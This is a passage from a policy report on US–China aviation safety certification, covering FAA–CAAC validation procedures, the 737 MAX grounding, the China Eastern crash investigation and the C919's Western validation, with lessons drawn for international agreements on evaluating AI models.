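The FAA could also review every section for supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to an existing design, and any technology new to the FAA as a whole. It could still review an exempt section if another safety element applied.

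Apart from those on structures, many of the exempt sections concern the cabin. Inspectors can check much of the cabin fairly directly, for example by burning a panel or measuring an aisle. The FAA kept the rule on system failures, under which an engineer must judge whether the manufacturer has considered every dangerous combination of faults. There are exceptions to this pattern, but the FAA may have found it easier to trust the CAAC's measurements than its judgement. This matters for AI because a finding that a model cannot help someone build a weapon depends heavily on judging whether the evaluators tried hard enough.

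The FAA put off writing a list for helicopters, balloons, engines and propellers until after a full technical validation of the first Chinese application, but it did not do this for airliners. Under the procedures, it "may" do a full validation of the first airliner, so it could also have started with a limited one, perhaps because of what it had learned from the ARJ21. The difference in scope would have been small because so much of the rulebook was on the list.

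A regulator can put a subject on the list if it lacks experience validating the other's products or has objective evidence of past problems. The CAAC can ask the FAA to remove a subject by submitting evidence of a "steady trend of infrequent gaps" between its findings and the FAA's on review. If the FAA keeps finding gaps, it can add subjects, but it must send the CAAC its evidence. Changes take effect after 30 days and apply only to new applications, so the FAA cannot use them to widen the review of an aircraft it is already considering.

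Adding a subject to the list is easier than removing one, because a lack of experience is enough to add it, while removal requires a record. The FAA can defend this, since it has no particular reason to trust work it has never seen. But a newcomer therefore starts with a long list and can shorten it only by submitting products for validation.

China has its own confidence-building list for American designs. The FAA's *Obtaining Certification Approval from China* mentions it alongside the CAAC's lists of special emphasis items and standards differences. In 2018 the FAA said it expected the two countries' confidence-building lists to differ, because each regulator would apply the same risk-based process but reach a different result. Huang's account suggests that China's list is much lighter in practice. One item on the CAAC's list of standards differences seems to require maintenance instructions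 in Chinese, although the FAA tells manufacturers that the CAAC accepts English ones.

### Audits, disputes and trade secrets

The two regulators must keep checking that their trust in each other is justified. Under the procedures, each must tell the other about significant changes to its own system, such as changes to its legal duties, key personnel or delegated tasks. They also agreed to set up a regular programme of audits. In a desktop audit, staff do a paper check of the findings behind a sample of validated approvals. If the results over time raise concerns, they can add sampling visits. The programme also covers factories, and the regulators track how long each kind of approval takes.

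These audits make light validation tolerable. An approval that gets no technical review at the time may still be sampled later, which gives the other regulator a reason to do careful work. The procedures leave the size of the sample, the frequency of the audits and any response to bad results to later agreement.

Huang regards this continuing supervision as a serious test for China. Formally, each authority supervises the other, but an unfavourable audit would have worse consequences for the CAAC than for the FAA. The FAA would then review more of each Chinese project, and the CAAC is less able to do the same to American ones.

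If the project managers cannot resolve a dispute, it goes to the heads of their local offices, then to the division directors, and finally to the executive director of the FAA's certification service and the director general of the CAAC's airworthiness department. If those two officials still disagree about a work plan, the FAA's position is that the plan ultimately belongs to the validating authority.

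In the procedures' short provisions on company secrets, both regulators agree that the data a manufacturer submits are its intellectual property. Neither may copy the data or show them to anyone outside the two agencies without written consent from the manufacturer or whoever else submitted them. Manufacturers follow their own regulator's guidance when sending the foreign regulator electronic data they consider proprietary. Most correspondence passes through the two regulators.

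Freedom-of-information laws complicate this promise. American law may exempt trade secrets from disclosure. Under Chinese rules, the CAAC may publish a trade secret without the owner's consent if it thinks secrecy could have a major impact on the public interest. The procedures require each regulator to help the other contact the company concerned, so that it can argue for an exemption. But they provide no penalty for a leak, and they could do little about an employee who secretly passed drawings to a competitor. Aircraft manufacturers seem to have accepted the risk in order to sell abroad, but the developer of a closed AI model would want much stronger protection before sending its weights to a foreign government.

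The design of the routes gives company data some protection, because the validating authority needs to see less when it reviews less of the technical work. A streamlined validation still involves a substantial application package, but not the detailed test reports that engineers might request in a technical validation. Trust in the other regulator can therefore reduce how much a company has to disclose, although regulators usually have to examine detailed data first to build that trust.

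### Faults after approval, and how to leave

After approval, the certificating authority continues to monitor the design. The procedures require it to tell the other regulator about every known unsafe condition and to send any compulsory repair order at the time of publication, or immediately in an emergency. The validating authority reports faults it notices in its own fleet to the certificating authority. If it has concerns, it can also ask for design data and the original findings, including those it chose not to examine before approval.

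Normally, each regulator adopts the other's repair orders after reviewing them. But paragraph 4.1.2 of the procedures gives the regulator of the country where an aircraft is registered "sole Authority" over the final action. If the FAA considers an American aircraft safe and the CAAC does not, the CAAC may act on its own view for Chinese-registered aircraft. It "should" consult the FAA before issuing its own order, but does not need the FAA's agreement. This limits the risk of mutual recognition, because a state that initially accepts the other's finding can still act on its own evidence later, as China did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

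Either regulator can leave the procedures on 60 days' written notice, without giving a reason. Either government can also end the 2005 agreement on 60 days' notice, which would end the procedures too. Termination does not affect actions already taken under the procedures, so existing approvals remain valid and airlines do not have to ground their aircraft because of a diplomatic dispute. The certificating authority's duty to monitor its country's designs also rests on the Chicago Convention, which would still apply.

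An easy exit makes such an agreement easier to sign, since neither side has to predict relations 20 years ahead, but it gives manufacturers little security. A company could spend years preparing for validation, then lose its route to approval in two months, before it has a certificate it could keep. An AI agreement with the same clause would put less investment at risk, because model evaluations take much less time, but the approvals that remained valid after an exit would soon cover only outdated models.

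### Who has used the procedures

There seems to be no published count of approvals in either direction. The available evidence suggests that use has been very one-sided.

Huang argued in 2019 that the procedures apply the same formal rules to both countries, but that the amount of review depends on experience, and the FAA has far more of it. He said China's review of American designs was already at or near the lightest level, and he expected American review of Chinese designs to stay heavy for a long time. He therefore predicted that American suppliers would reach the Chinese market faster, with streamlined approvals in three months or less, and would take business from Chinese suppliers.

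The FAA's *Validation of Civil Aviation Authority of China (CAAC) Engine & Propeller Products*, last updated in July 2024, still described the lists of standards differences as "to be developed upon first application". This suggests that no Chinese engine or propeller manufacturer had applied almost seven years after the procedures took effect. In 2017, a CAAC official told He that the agency encouraged Comac to apply for American certificates for the ARJ21 and the C919, but the ARJ21 still had none in late 2021.

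Applications by American manufacturers for Chinese type certificates are routine enough that the FAA publishes a checklist. *Country Specific Steps to Obtain China Type Certificate (TC)*, updated in January 2025, lists which tasks fall to the manufacturer, the FAA and the CAAC, and how long the CAAC has for each early step.

China has also benefited. According to Huang, American products made up about half of the Chinese airline fleet, so Chinese airlines gain when the CAAC accepts American repair designs directly. They can also import used aircraft more easily. When they return one to the United States, they no longer have to remove every Chinese modification first, because the FAA may accept the modification or consider an application for it. China can now export certain replacement parts to the United States without a separate FAA approval.

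But these benefits give the FAA little reason to rely on the CAAC for whole aircraft. To shorten the confidence-building list, the CAAC needs a record of projects in which the FAA checked the CAAC's findings and found few gaps. It can build that record only if Chinese manufacturers apply, and they have less reason to apply while the list is long and there are few American customers.

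## The Boeing 737 MAX grounding and the China Eastern crash

In March 2019 the CAAC stopped Chinese airlines from flying the Boeing 737 MAX, two days before the FAA acted. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and China had relied on that finding, which turned out to be wrong. Three years later an older Boeing 737 crashed in southern China. American investigators helped read its flight recorders, but the United States and everyone else depended on China to be open about the accident, and the CAAC has still not published a cause.

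### How the MAX passed its American certification

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a modified version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. Its rules for modified designs required Boeing to show only that the changed parts, and the parts those changes affected, met the applicable standards.

One addition was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds after flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably when close to a stall. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans and some of its safety documents to describe this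 much more powerful version.

The FAA (2022) later listed three safety problems with MCAS: it relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, it could reset and push the nose down repeatedly, and it had too much authority over the stabiliser. Boeing's analysis had assumed that a pilot would recognise a false activation within one second and react within three more. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move only a little over one degree in that time. But the panel found no studies supporting these reaction times, and a NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer ones. A description of MCAS had also disappeared from the draft crew manual in early 2016, so the FAA staff who assessed pilot training did not fully understand the system.

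The FAA had authorised a unit inside Boeing to make many of the findings on its behalf. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, this unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans, and delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated that to Boeing too. The panel believed that the FAA would probably have obtained a safer design if it had stayed involved. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the unit's employees.

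The panel criticized the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge what Boeing was doing. FAA staff had heard of the system, but the details were scattered among documents that went to different groups. The panel did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation regulators use.

A Chinese regulator that relies on an American approval may therefore be relying on the judgement of a Boeing employee. Closer Chinese review might not have helped much. MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations had not anticipated, and the safety elements in the 2017 procedures should catch this kind of novelty. But a validating authority learns about novel features mainly from the manufacturer and the certificating authority, and the FAA's specialists had missed the significance of this one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which had far more experience than the CAAC of validating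 Boeing aircraft, had also approved the MAX.

### China grounds the aircraft first

A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Nine days later the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to tell pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved on its own, but it let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off. The two accidents killed 346 people, and investigators suspected that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to force the nose down in both, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*.

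On 11 March the CAAC ordered Chinese airlines to ground the MAX by six that evening. They had almost 100 of the aircraft, more than the airlines of any other country. The CAAC pointed out that the two accidents looked similar and that both jets were new and had crashed soon after take-off. The same day, the FAA told other regulators that it still considered the MAX airworthy, and on 12 March it said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. EASA suspended MAX flights that day. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite tracking.

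The FAA was waiting for data that connected the accidents. The CAAC acted on the coincidence of two crashes, which was already strong evidence. The panel's chairman put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. If the MAX fleet had made about half a million flights by then, which is a fair estimate, an aircraft of average safety would have had less than a 2% chance of two or more fatal crashes. That figure somewhat overstates the case against the MAX, because with many types of airliner in service, one of them will occasionally be that unlucky. The similarity of the two flights strengthens the case. Keeping the MAX in service could have killed another planeload of passengers, while a mistaken grounding would have cost the airlines some money for a few weeks.

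The CAAC needed no permission to ground the MAX, because the regulator where an aircraft is registered has the final say over whether it flies. In *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, Hart (2019) gave another reason for other countries not to simply wait for the FAA. Hart had headed the American accident investigation board and had chaired the international panel. When the FAA grounded the DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 787 in 2013, the faults were mechanical, and the country that built the aircraft took the lead. The danger from the MAX also depended on how pilots responded, since a Lion Air crew had coped with the same failure the day before the crash. Hart concluded that every country that licenses and trains pilots has to take part in such decisions.

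The danger from an AI model also depends on its users and the country where they use it, so Hart's argument applies fairly well to AI. A government's power to withdraw trust would be more limited than it is in aviation. The CAAC could stop almost 100 aircraft in a day because it knew where each one was. A government could similarly block access to a model that runs on its developer's servers, although some users would get around the block. But it could not recall a model whose weights people had already downloaded, so it would have more reason to be careful before release.

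### Chinese officials help to review the FAA

The FAA invited nine foreign authorities, including the CAAC, to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The panel started work in the spring of 2019, during the US–China trade war. Hart described it as the first time an aviation safety regulator had volunteered for what was essentially an international peer review and then published the result. The CAAC was now helping to assess the FAA, whose own long assessment of the CAAC on the ARJ21 had ended without an endorsement four years earlier.

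Hart's 28 colleagues met in Seattle three times, for four weeks in all. They questioned Boeing and FAA staff and spent two weeks reading the certification documents that Boeing held. They also tried Boeing's engineering simulator and found that its manual trim wheel, which moves the stabiliser, did not reproduce the forces in the real aircraft. None of the team's FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX.

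Taking part in the Joint Authorities Technical Review gave the CAAC a much closer look at American certification work than its ordinary reviews of Boeing applications did. The CAAC's own contribution is unclear, because the panel did not attribute its recommendations to particular members or check whether they all agreed. The panel also complained that restrictions on safety information, which stemmed from the accident investigations, had reduced its capacity and efficiency.

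*International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, an article on the trade site AviationPros, called the panel's findings a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among regulators. The FAA had kept the question of when the MAX should fly again out of the panel's remit, and each authority answered it separately.

### Why the MAX took so long to return in China

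The CAAC set three conditions for the aircraft's return. Boeing's design changes had to receive airworthiness approval, pilots had to complete effective retraining, and the accident investigations had to reach clear conclusions, which the changes had to address. In March 2021, after American and European regulators had approved the aircraft, a CAAC official said that Boeing still had to resolve major safety concerns before a test flight. Boeing sent a MAX to Shanghai that August, and it made its test flight there on the 11th. On 2 December the CAAC issued an airworthiness directive, a compulsory order listing the changes each aircraft needed, and accepted that these changes would make the aircraft safe.

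| Regulator | Grounded the MAX | Approved its return | First passenger flight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAAC | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | 13 January 2023 |
| EASA | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | February 2021 |
| FAA | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 29 December 2020 |

Deliveries of new jets took even longer to resume. In December 2023 HKFP, a Hong Kong news site, reported that Boeing was holding about 85 finished MAX jets for Chinese customers. China Southern took the first of them in January 2024. Deliveries paused again that spring while the CAAC examined the battery in a new cockpit voice recorder, and once more in April 2025 during a dispute over tariffs.

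There is a reasonable technical case for the delay up to December 2021. The FAA had just made a serious mistake on this system, so other regulators had good reason to check the repair themselves, and EASA also took longer than the FAA. The CAAC announced its conditions in advance and approved the aircraft after a test flight, much as one would expect from a cautious regulator. The pandemic made it harder to bring Boeing's test team into China. The grounding also left Chinese airlines with expensive aircraft they could not use, which makes a purely political motive somewhat less likely.

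Some suspect that politics delayed the CAAC's decision, partly because it came more than a year after the FAA's approval and ten months after EASA's. The CAAC said little in public about the concerns that kept it from acting sooner. It also did not apply its third condition strictly, since Ethiopia published its final accident report only in December 2022, a year after the Chinese directive. In September 2021 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, accused the Chinese government of keeping its airlines from buying tens of billions of dollars' worth of American aircraft. HKFP noted that Boeing executives at times suggested that diplomatic tension was holding up deliveries. Raimondo and the Boeing executives were interested parties, and neither she nor they showed that anyone had told the CAAC's engineers to slow down.

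The wait after the directive is harder to explain on safety grounds, because the CAAC had already accepted the repair. Weak demand probably explains some of it. Under China's strict pandemic controls, airlines had few passengers in 2022 and little need for more aircraft, and the MAX returned about a month after the government relaxed those controls. But Chinese air travel recovered during 2023, and the finished jets were still in the United States. The 2025 pause shows that Beijing was willing to use deliveries in a trade dispute, though it is weak evidence about the CAAC's motives four years earlier. On balance, the approval looks mostly technical, but politics seems to explain at least part of the delay in deliveries.

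An AI agreement would leave the same uncertainty. A government that distrusts another's evaluation can always ask for one more test, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was worried about the model or wanted a concession on trade. Its motive would be easier to judge if it published a list of its technical concerns.

### What the accident rules required after the China Eastern crash

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou fell from about 29,000 feet and hit a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. The 737-800 is an older model than the MAX and does not have MCAS.

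Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an accident happens runs the investigation, so the CAAC was in charge of the China Eastern investigation. The country that designed and built the aircraft may appoint a representative, with technical advisers, who takes part and must share relevant information. The United States sent the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agency separate from the FAA, with advisers from the FAA, Boeing and the engine maker CFM. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that, under the same rules, a participating state may not reveal the progress or findings of an investigation without the consent of the state conducting it.

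The investigating state should also give the public a first report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. If it misses that date, it should issue a statement on every anniversary, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Four years after deadly China Eastern plane crash, investigators offer no answers* (2026). No international body can force it to do so.

The NTSB's main contribution was to recover the recordings. AIN's *Cockpit Voice Recorder from China Eastern 737 Sent to U.S* (2022) reported that the cockpit voice recorder had reached the NTSB's Washington laboratory by 4 April. Engineers from the NTSB and the CAAC worked on both recorders together. The first audio they extracted was unintelligible. The air-accident blog Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735* describes how the NTSB traced the problem to broken connections in the memory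 unit, rebuilt a connector and straightened its pins. The audio from all four channels was then of "excellent" quality. The NTSB gave the audio to the CAAC and, following normal practice, kept no copy, but it kept its working files from the flight data recorder because it expected to help the CAAC with the final report.

### What China published, and what came out anyway

The CAAC issued a preliminary report in April 2022 and a statement in March 2023 that called the accident "very complicated and extremely rare". In a March 2024 update, it said it had found nothing wrong with the qualifications of the crew and maintenance staff, the aircraft before take-off, the weather or the radio communications. None of the three documents gave a cause, and the CAAC published nothing on the anniversaries in 2025 and 2026. When a Chinese citizen formally requested the progress report in May 2025, the CAAC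 refused, saying its release might endanger "national security and social stability", according to Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735* (2026).

American officials had begun to leak much earlier. In May 2022 the Wall Street Journal quoted a person familiar with their preliminary assessment as saying that the plane "did what it was told to do by someone in the cockpit". Regan's *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* recounts the CAAC's denial that anyone had crashed the aircraft intentionally.

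Another request from a Chinese citizen, made to the NTSB in January 2026 under the US Freedom of Information Act, was more successful. The NTSB found 2,818 relevant pages and released 1,959 of them at the end of April, along with flight data. The released pages included a technical report on the recorders that NTSB engineers had finished on 1 July 2022.

The flight data show that the fuel switches for both engines moved to the cutoff position at about the same moment while the aircraft was cruising normally. The engines slowed, the autopilot disengaged, and someone pushed the control columns forward. The control wheels swung back and forth as the aircraft rolled. The flight data recorder had no battery, so it stopped at about 26,000 feet, when the engines no longer supplied electricity. The voice recorder had a battery, so its audio probably covers much more of the descent. Only the CAAC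 can release that audio.

A pilot has to pull each of these switches out of a locked position before moving it, so John Cox, a safety consultant and former airline pilot, thought someone had probably moved them deliberately, according to the Associated Press's *New data on 2022 China plane crash suggests cockpit struggle* (2026). Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, took the control wheels' movements as a sign that two people were fighting over them. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026), Cox agreed that the data suggested a struggle but called the evidence "not overwhelming or totally conclusive".

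The case for a deliberate fuel cutoff is strong. Chen and Broderick's *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* reports that the American analysis found no technical fault that would explain the accident. But the NTSB's report only describes the recordings and does not name a probable cause. As the aviation consultant Tony Stanton told Regan, the data do not prove who moved the switches or why. Three pilots were in the cockpit, and the voice recording is the best evidence of what each did.

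China has not addressed the question. The CAAC and the airline did not reply to Reuters, and a foreign ministry spokesperson declined to answer, according to Malay Mail (2026). Fliegerfaust reports that Chinese platforms began removing posts about the documents within about a day. *House Panel Calls for Ban on FAA Certification of Chinese Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a congressional committee cited the missing findings in November 2026 when it urged the FAA to stop certifying Chinese aircraft.

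Other countries have also published accident reports late or resisted such findings. Fliegerfaust cites an airline industry statistic that investigators completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with their obligations. Egypt never accepted the NTSB's conclusion that a pilot had brought down EgyptAir Flight 990 in 1999. But Egypt at least argued its case in public, whereas the CAAC has rejected the most likely explanation without offering another.

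### Why the agreements did not force an answer

The 2005 agreement and the 2017 procedures were of little help to the United States after the China Eastern crash. Their reporting duties cover faults in the product, and a pilot switching off two healthy engines would not be a fault in the aircraft. The embarrassing facts probably concerned a Chinese crew and a state-owned Chinese airline, so they fell under Annex 13, where disclosure depended on the CAAC.

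The United States, as the state of design, most needed to know whether thousands of other 737-800s had a dangerous defect. American officials could nevertheless judge this without waiting for a Chinese report, because their engineers had worked on the recorder themselves and their investigators had read the flight data by July 2022. Regulators elsewhere had to infer the answer from the lack of any American order to ground or repair the type. Airlines got much less of the information they needed to prevent another such crash.

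American law allowed the public release. A federal statute requires the NTSB to keep its records on a foreign investigation confidential only until the other country issues its final report or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first. China therefore could not keep the American files closed by delaying its own report indefinitely.

Suppose an American AI model helped someone attack a Chinese power station. Investigators in China would have the damaged equipment, but if the model ran on its developer's servers, the record of what it did would be in the United States. China would depend on the Americans to share that record, and the company and its government might find it as awkward as the CAAC apparently finds the cockpit audio. The two governments would be much more likely to agree on access before such an incident than after it. They could require developers to preserve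 certain logs, let investigators from both countries read them together and each keep a copy, and set a date after which either side may publish.

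## The C919 airliner under export controls and political pressure

The C919, a single-aisle jet built by Comac, is China's first large modern airliner and competes directly with the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. This makes it the best test so far of whether a recognition agreement can open a rival's market. By December 2026 it had a Chinese type certificate but no American or European one. The US had restricted exports of its parts and engines, and China had temporarily stopped Chinese airlines from taking delivery of Boeing jets. The 2005 agreement seems to have survived these restrictions, partly because it required so little of either government.

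### Service in China and nearby

Comac rolled out the first C919 in November 2015. AVweb's *Chinese Roll Out C919 Jet* reports that the aircraft seats up to 168 people and that Comac already had 517 orders from 21 customers, most of them Chinese. The CAAC issued the type certificate at an event on 29 September 2022. AviTrader's *China’s first narrow-body jet, the C919, obtains domestic certification in muted ceremony* (2022) says Comac refused to discuss the event. Passenger flights began in May 2023.

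Production of the C919 has been slow. Comac had delivered 37 of the jets by July 2026, all to Chinese airlines (Chen, 2026, *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*). Airbus delivered 81 aircraft in May 2026 alone, according to Euronext.

The C919 has begun to fly abroad, but only with Chinese airlines. *Can China's C919 jet take on Boeing and Airbus?* (Euronews, 2026) dates its first international flight to August 2026, presumably counting only passenger services, since a C919 had flown to the Dubai air show in November 2025. *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) reports that Air China was flying it to Ulaanbaatar by late 2026. Mongolia did not have to approve the design for these flights, because a visiting aircraft can fly on its Chinese certificate of airworthiness.

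A Mongolian airline that wanted to register its own C919 would need Mongolia's regulator to accept the design. Some Asian regulators have accepted Comac's smaller jet, the C909 (formerly the ARJ21), without waiting for the FAA or EASA. Wu counts nine C909s with airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam, and Air Cambodia agreed in July 2026 to buy 20.

Larger foreign airlines are more cautious about the C919. Bryan Foong, who runs the airline business of Malaysia Aviation Group, said in *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026) that opportunities for the aircraft might come in 2035 or later. He wants its certificate to be acceptable to Malaysia and to the countries the group flies to, many of which rely on the American and European assessments. An FAA or EASA certificate would therefore help Comac sell aircraft in countries that have no part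 in either agreement, even if no American or European airline bought one.

### No known application to the FAA

Neither Comac nor the FAA appears to have announced an application for an American type certificate for the C919. In 2015 AVweb, citing Reuters, wrote that the FAA had not agreed to certify the jet despite five years of effort. Most of that effort went into the FAA's assessment of the CAAC's work on the ARJ21, which had to succeed before a Chinese airliner manufacturer could apply.

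The 2017 procedures removed this obstacle. But the analysts Lee surveyed in early 2023 for *Why China's C919 is years away from flying in the US, Europe* still expected American and European approval to take years, despite the agreements with both. One told the South China Morning Post that Comac might seek FAA or EASA approval for the C919 one day, but he doubted it would be a priority. In November 2026 Ryan confirmed that the jet had no FAA type certificate.

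So the FAA has probably never had to decide whether to accept the CAAC's findings on the C919. Comac has good reasons not to apply. The FAA's list of areas for further confidence building covers most of the airliner rules, which makes a long and intrusive review likely. The procedures also normally require evidence of market interest, and no American airline is known to have ordered the aircraft. An application would give American politicians a specific decision to oppose. The C919 is therefore little evidence of how well the 2017 procedures work for an airliner, but it suggests that the right to apply was not worth much to Comac, the company best placed to use it.

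### Restrictions on parts, engines and deliveries

Comac depends on American suppliers, which may need a US export licence to sell even some ordinary civil goods to a "military end-user", a company that Washington believes supports a foreign military. In late 2020 the US Commerce Department was reportedly considering naming Comac and 88 other Chinese firms as military end-users. *China's COMAC*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that a strict version of the rule could ground the ARJ21 and interrupt work on the C919. CSIS accepted that Comac had military connections but opposed the sanctions.

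The restrictions that followed delayed Comac but did not stop it. In autumn 2021 the trade news service ch-aviation, citing Reuters, reported that a military end-user designation had made it much harder for American suppliers to get export licences. It attributed the designation to the Defense Department, although the Commerce Department handles such licences. Suppliers were getting licences again by then, but the backlog still affected certification and production. Comac had planned to certify the jet and deliver the first one by the end of 2021, but the jet was certified nine months after that deadline. The pandemic probably caused some of the delay.

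In 2025 both governments used aircraft in a wider trade dispute. In April, as the two countries raised tariffs on each other, Beijing told Chinese airlines to stop accepting Boeing jets, and Boeing flew several finished aircraft back to the United States. Beijing lifted the order in May, after a tariff truce. Around the end of that month, Washington suspended the licences that allowed GE Aerospace to ship LEAP-1C engines for the C919, in a quarrel that also involved Chinese limits on rare earth exports. It restored them in July.

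CFM, a joint venture between GE Aerospace and the French company Safran, makes the LEAP-1C, the C919's only Western engine. The FAA and EASA both certified it on 21 December 2016, according to GE Aerospace's *A LEAP forward* (2016). The engine's safety did not change when Washington suspended the export licences, because a licence shows only that the government allows a particular customer to have a product. The 2005 agreement covers only safety approvals, so Washington could block the engine exports, and Beijing could refuse the Boeing aircraft, without breaching it.

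Comac's deliveries fell 35% in 2026, even though the licences had been restored. CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*, published on 3 December, attributes the fall to trade tensions that limited Comac's access to Western engines and avionics. CAPA points out that replacing foreign parts with Chinese ones, the obvious response, could make it harder to win confidence outside China. It would also complicate certification, because the FAA and EASA have already approved the C919's current engine and would both have to examine a Chinese replacement. Export controls can therefore make recognition more difficult even when the regulators have a good relationship.

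### The European examination

The European Union and China signed an aviation safety agreement in May 2019, and it took effect in September 2020. Like the US–China agreement, it lets each side validate the other's designs by relying partly on the first regulator's work. The C919 has progressed much further toward validation in Europe than in the United States.

| | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with China | Signed 2005, detailed procedures 2017 | Signed 2019, in force 2020 |
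| Application for the C919 | None publicly known | Validation under way |
| Flights by its own test pilots | None publicly known | Confirmed in January 2026 |
| Type certificate by December 2026 | No | No |

EASA's acting head told Reuters that no European airline had asked the agency to speed up its approval of the C919, Fortune (2024) reported. Florian Guillermet, who took over the agency later that year, said in April 2025 that certification would take another three to six years.

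EASA certifies a design in four steps. Its staff familiarise themselves with the aircraft and decide which rules apply, agree a programme for showing compliance, check that compliance, and then resolve any remaining issues and grant the certificate. Test flights are part of the third step. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reports that EASA confirmed in January that it had flown the C919 in Shanghai.

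By July the flights were nearly finished, and two people familiar with them told Chen that the European pilots had found "no major hardware risks". The pilots had pushed the aircraft to extremes, including deliberate stalls, and collected data to compare with the certification rules. The finding is encouraging for Comac, but the sources are anonymous, and their account does not rule out problems with the software or paperwork. They also cautioned that finishing the flights did not mean certification was imminent.

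European regulators were also following how the jet wears with use. In June 2026 the oldest C919s were having their first deep maintenance checks. In *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch*, Chen (2026) expected these checks to provide evidence of long-term durability. EASA had not announced a certificate by early December, and on 20 November Wu still described Western validation as a multi-year process.

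### Why EASA flies an aircraft that China has already approved

EASA's pilots flew the C919 after the CAAC's pilots had tested it for years. Even under a recognition agreement, EASA has a reason to want its own pilots' opinion, because a table of results cannot show whether an aircraft meets some of the rules. Both the American and the European rules require, for example, that a pilot can move an airliner from one flight condition to another "without exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". Two experienced pilots can feel the same control forces and disagree about how much skill is exceptional. The FAA likewise kept every rule on flight performance and handling on its list of subjects for closer review.

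The flights also let EASA check a sample of the CAAC's work, as the FAA did with the ARJ21. If a few of EASA's results differed greatly from the Chinese reports, it would have reason to check many more of them. EASA could not find these discrepancies by reading the reports alone, because a test can be done carelessly and still be written up neatly.

A third reason is that EASA would have to respond if a European-registered C919 had a serious fault after certification. It would need people who already knew the aircraft, and it could not be sure that the CAAC would tell it everything. EASA had learned this from the 737 MAX, which it approved in 2017 while relying heavily on the FAA. In September 2020, EASA's pilots flew the redesigned MAX themselves before the agency let it return to service, even though the FAA was an older and more trusted partner than the CAAC.

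Evaluators of AI models could borrow this method. Suppose China's evaluators had run 200 tests on a Chinese model and reported that it could not help an amateur make a biological weapon. American evaluators could repeat the 20 tests in which elicitation matters most. EASA's pilots worked in Comac's aircraft in Shanghai, and American evaluators could similarly work on the developer's premises, so that the model's weights never left China. However, this would expose their best elicitation methods to the developer.

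### Airbus jets and European independence

In early 2026 China stopped almost 20 finished Airbus aircraft from reaching Chinese airlines. Airbus chief executive Guillaume Faury said on 28 April that the problem had been resolved and the aircraft would ship in the second quarter, according to The Standard's *China stalls Airbus approvals to pressure Europe on homegrown Chinese jets*. Airbus described the cause only as "administrative". The delayed aircraft made up a little over 2% of the 870 that Airbus hoped to deliver that year, but they were the main reason its inventory rose by much more than it had a year earlier.

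Euronext cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that China appeared to be pressuring EASA over the C919. *China Delays Airbus Approvals to Pressure Europe on Chinese Jets* (Shah, Zhu and Yu, 2026) reports that Bloomberg had a similar account, which Reuters could not immediately verify. EASA replied that its work on the aircraft was "progressing with the full cooperation" of the Chinese authorities and Comac.

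If China did intend to pressure EASA, it did not get a certificate as a result. The pressure may have encouraged European officials to move faster, but the progress reported in July is weak evidence of this, because EASA's pilots were flying the jet in January, before the dispute became public. The timing and the two anonymous accounts make the accusation plausible, and China had held back Boeing jets for political reasons the year before.

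China Eastern later placed multibillion-dollar orders with Airbus. Tang (2026), in *EU isn’t just selling aircraft to China. It’s helping strengthen a competitor*, interprets these orders, too, as leverage towards a long-term goal. Tang may be right, but if both refusing and buying European aircraft count as pressure, China's purchases alone cannot show what it wants from EASA. Chinese airlines also need the planes. Boeing expects China's commercial fleet to more than double in 20 years, to over 9,800 aircraft.

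EASA has some protection from pressure because it can point to a fixed sequence of steps and to rules that it did not write for the C919. An AI evaluator would have less protection because its thresholds depend partly on judgement. A government that wanted a favourable finding could argue for one more easily, and outsiders would find it harder to notice if it succeeded.

### The House committee's recommendation

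On 19 November 2026, the House Select Committee on China, chaired by Republican John Moolenaar, published the report *China's Wingmen* after a yearlong investigation. The report recommends, among other things, that the FAA not certify aircraft manufactured in China (Select Committee on the CCP, *Investigation Details How Western Government Policy Enabled China's Rise in the Skies*, 2026).

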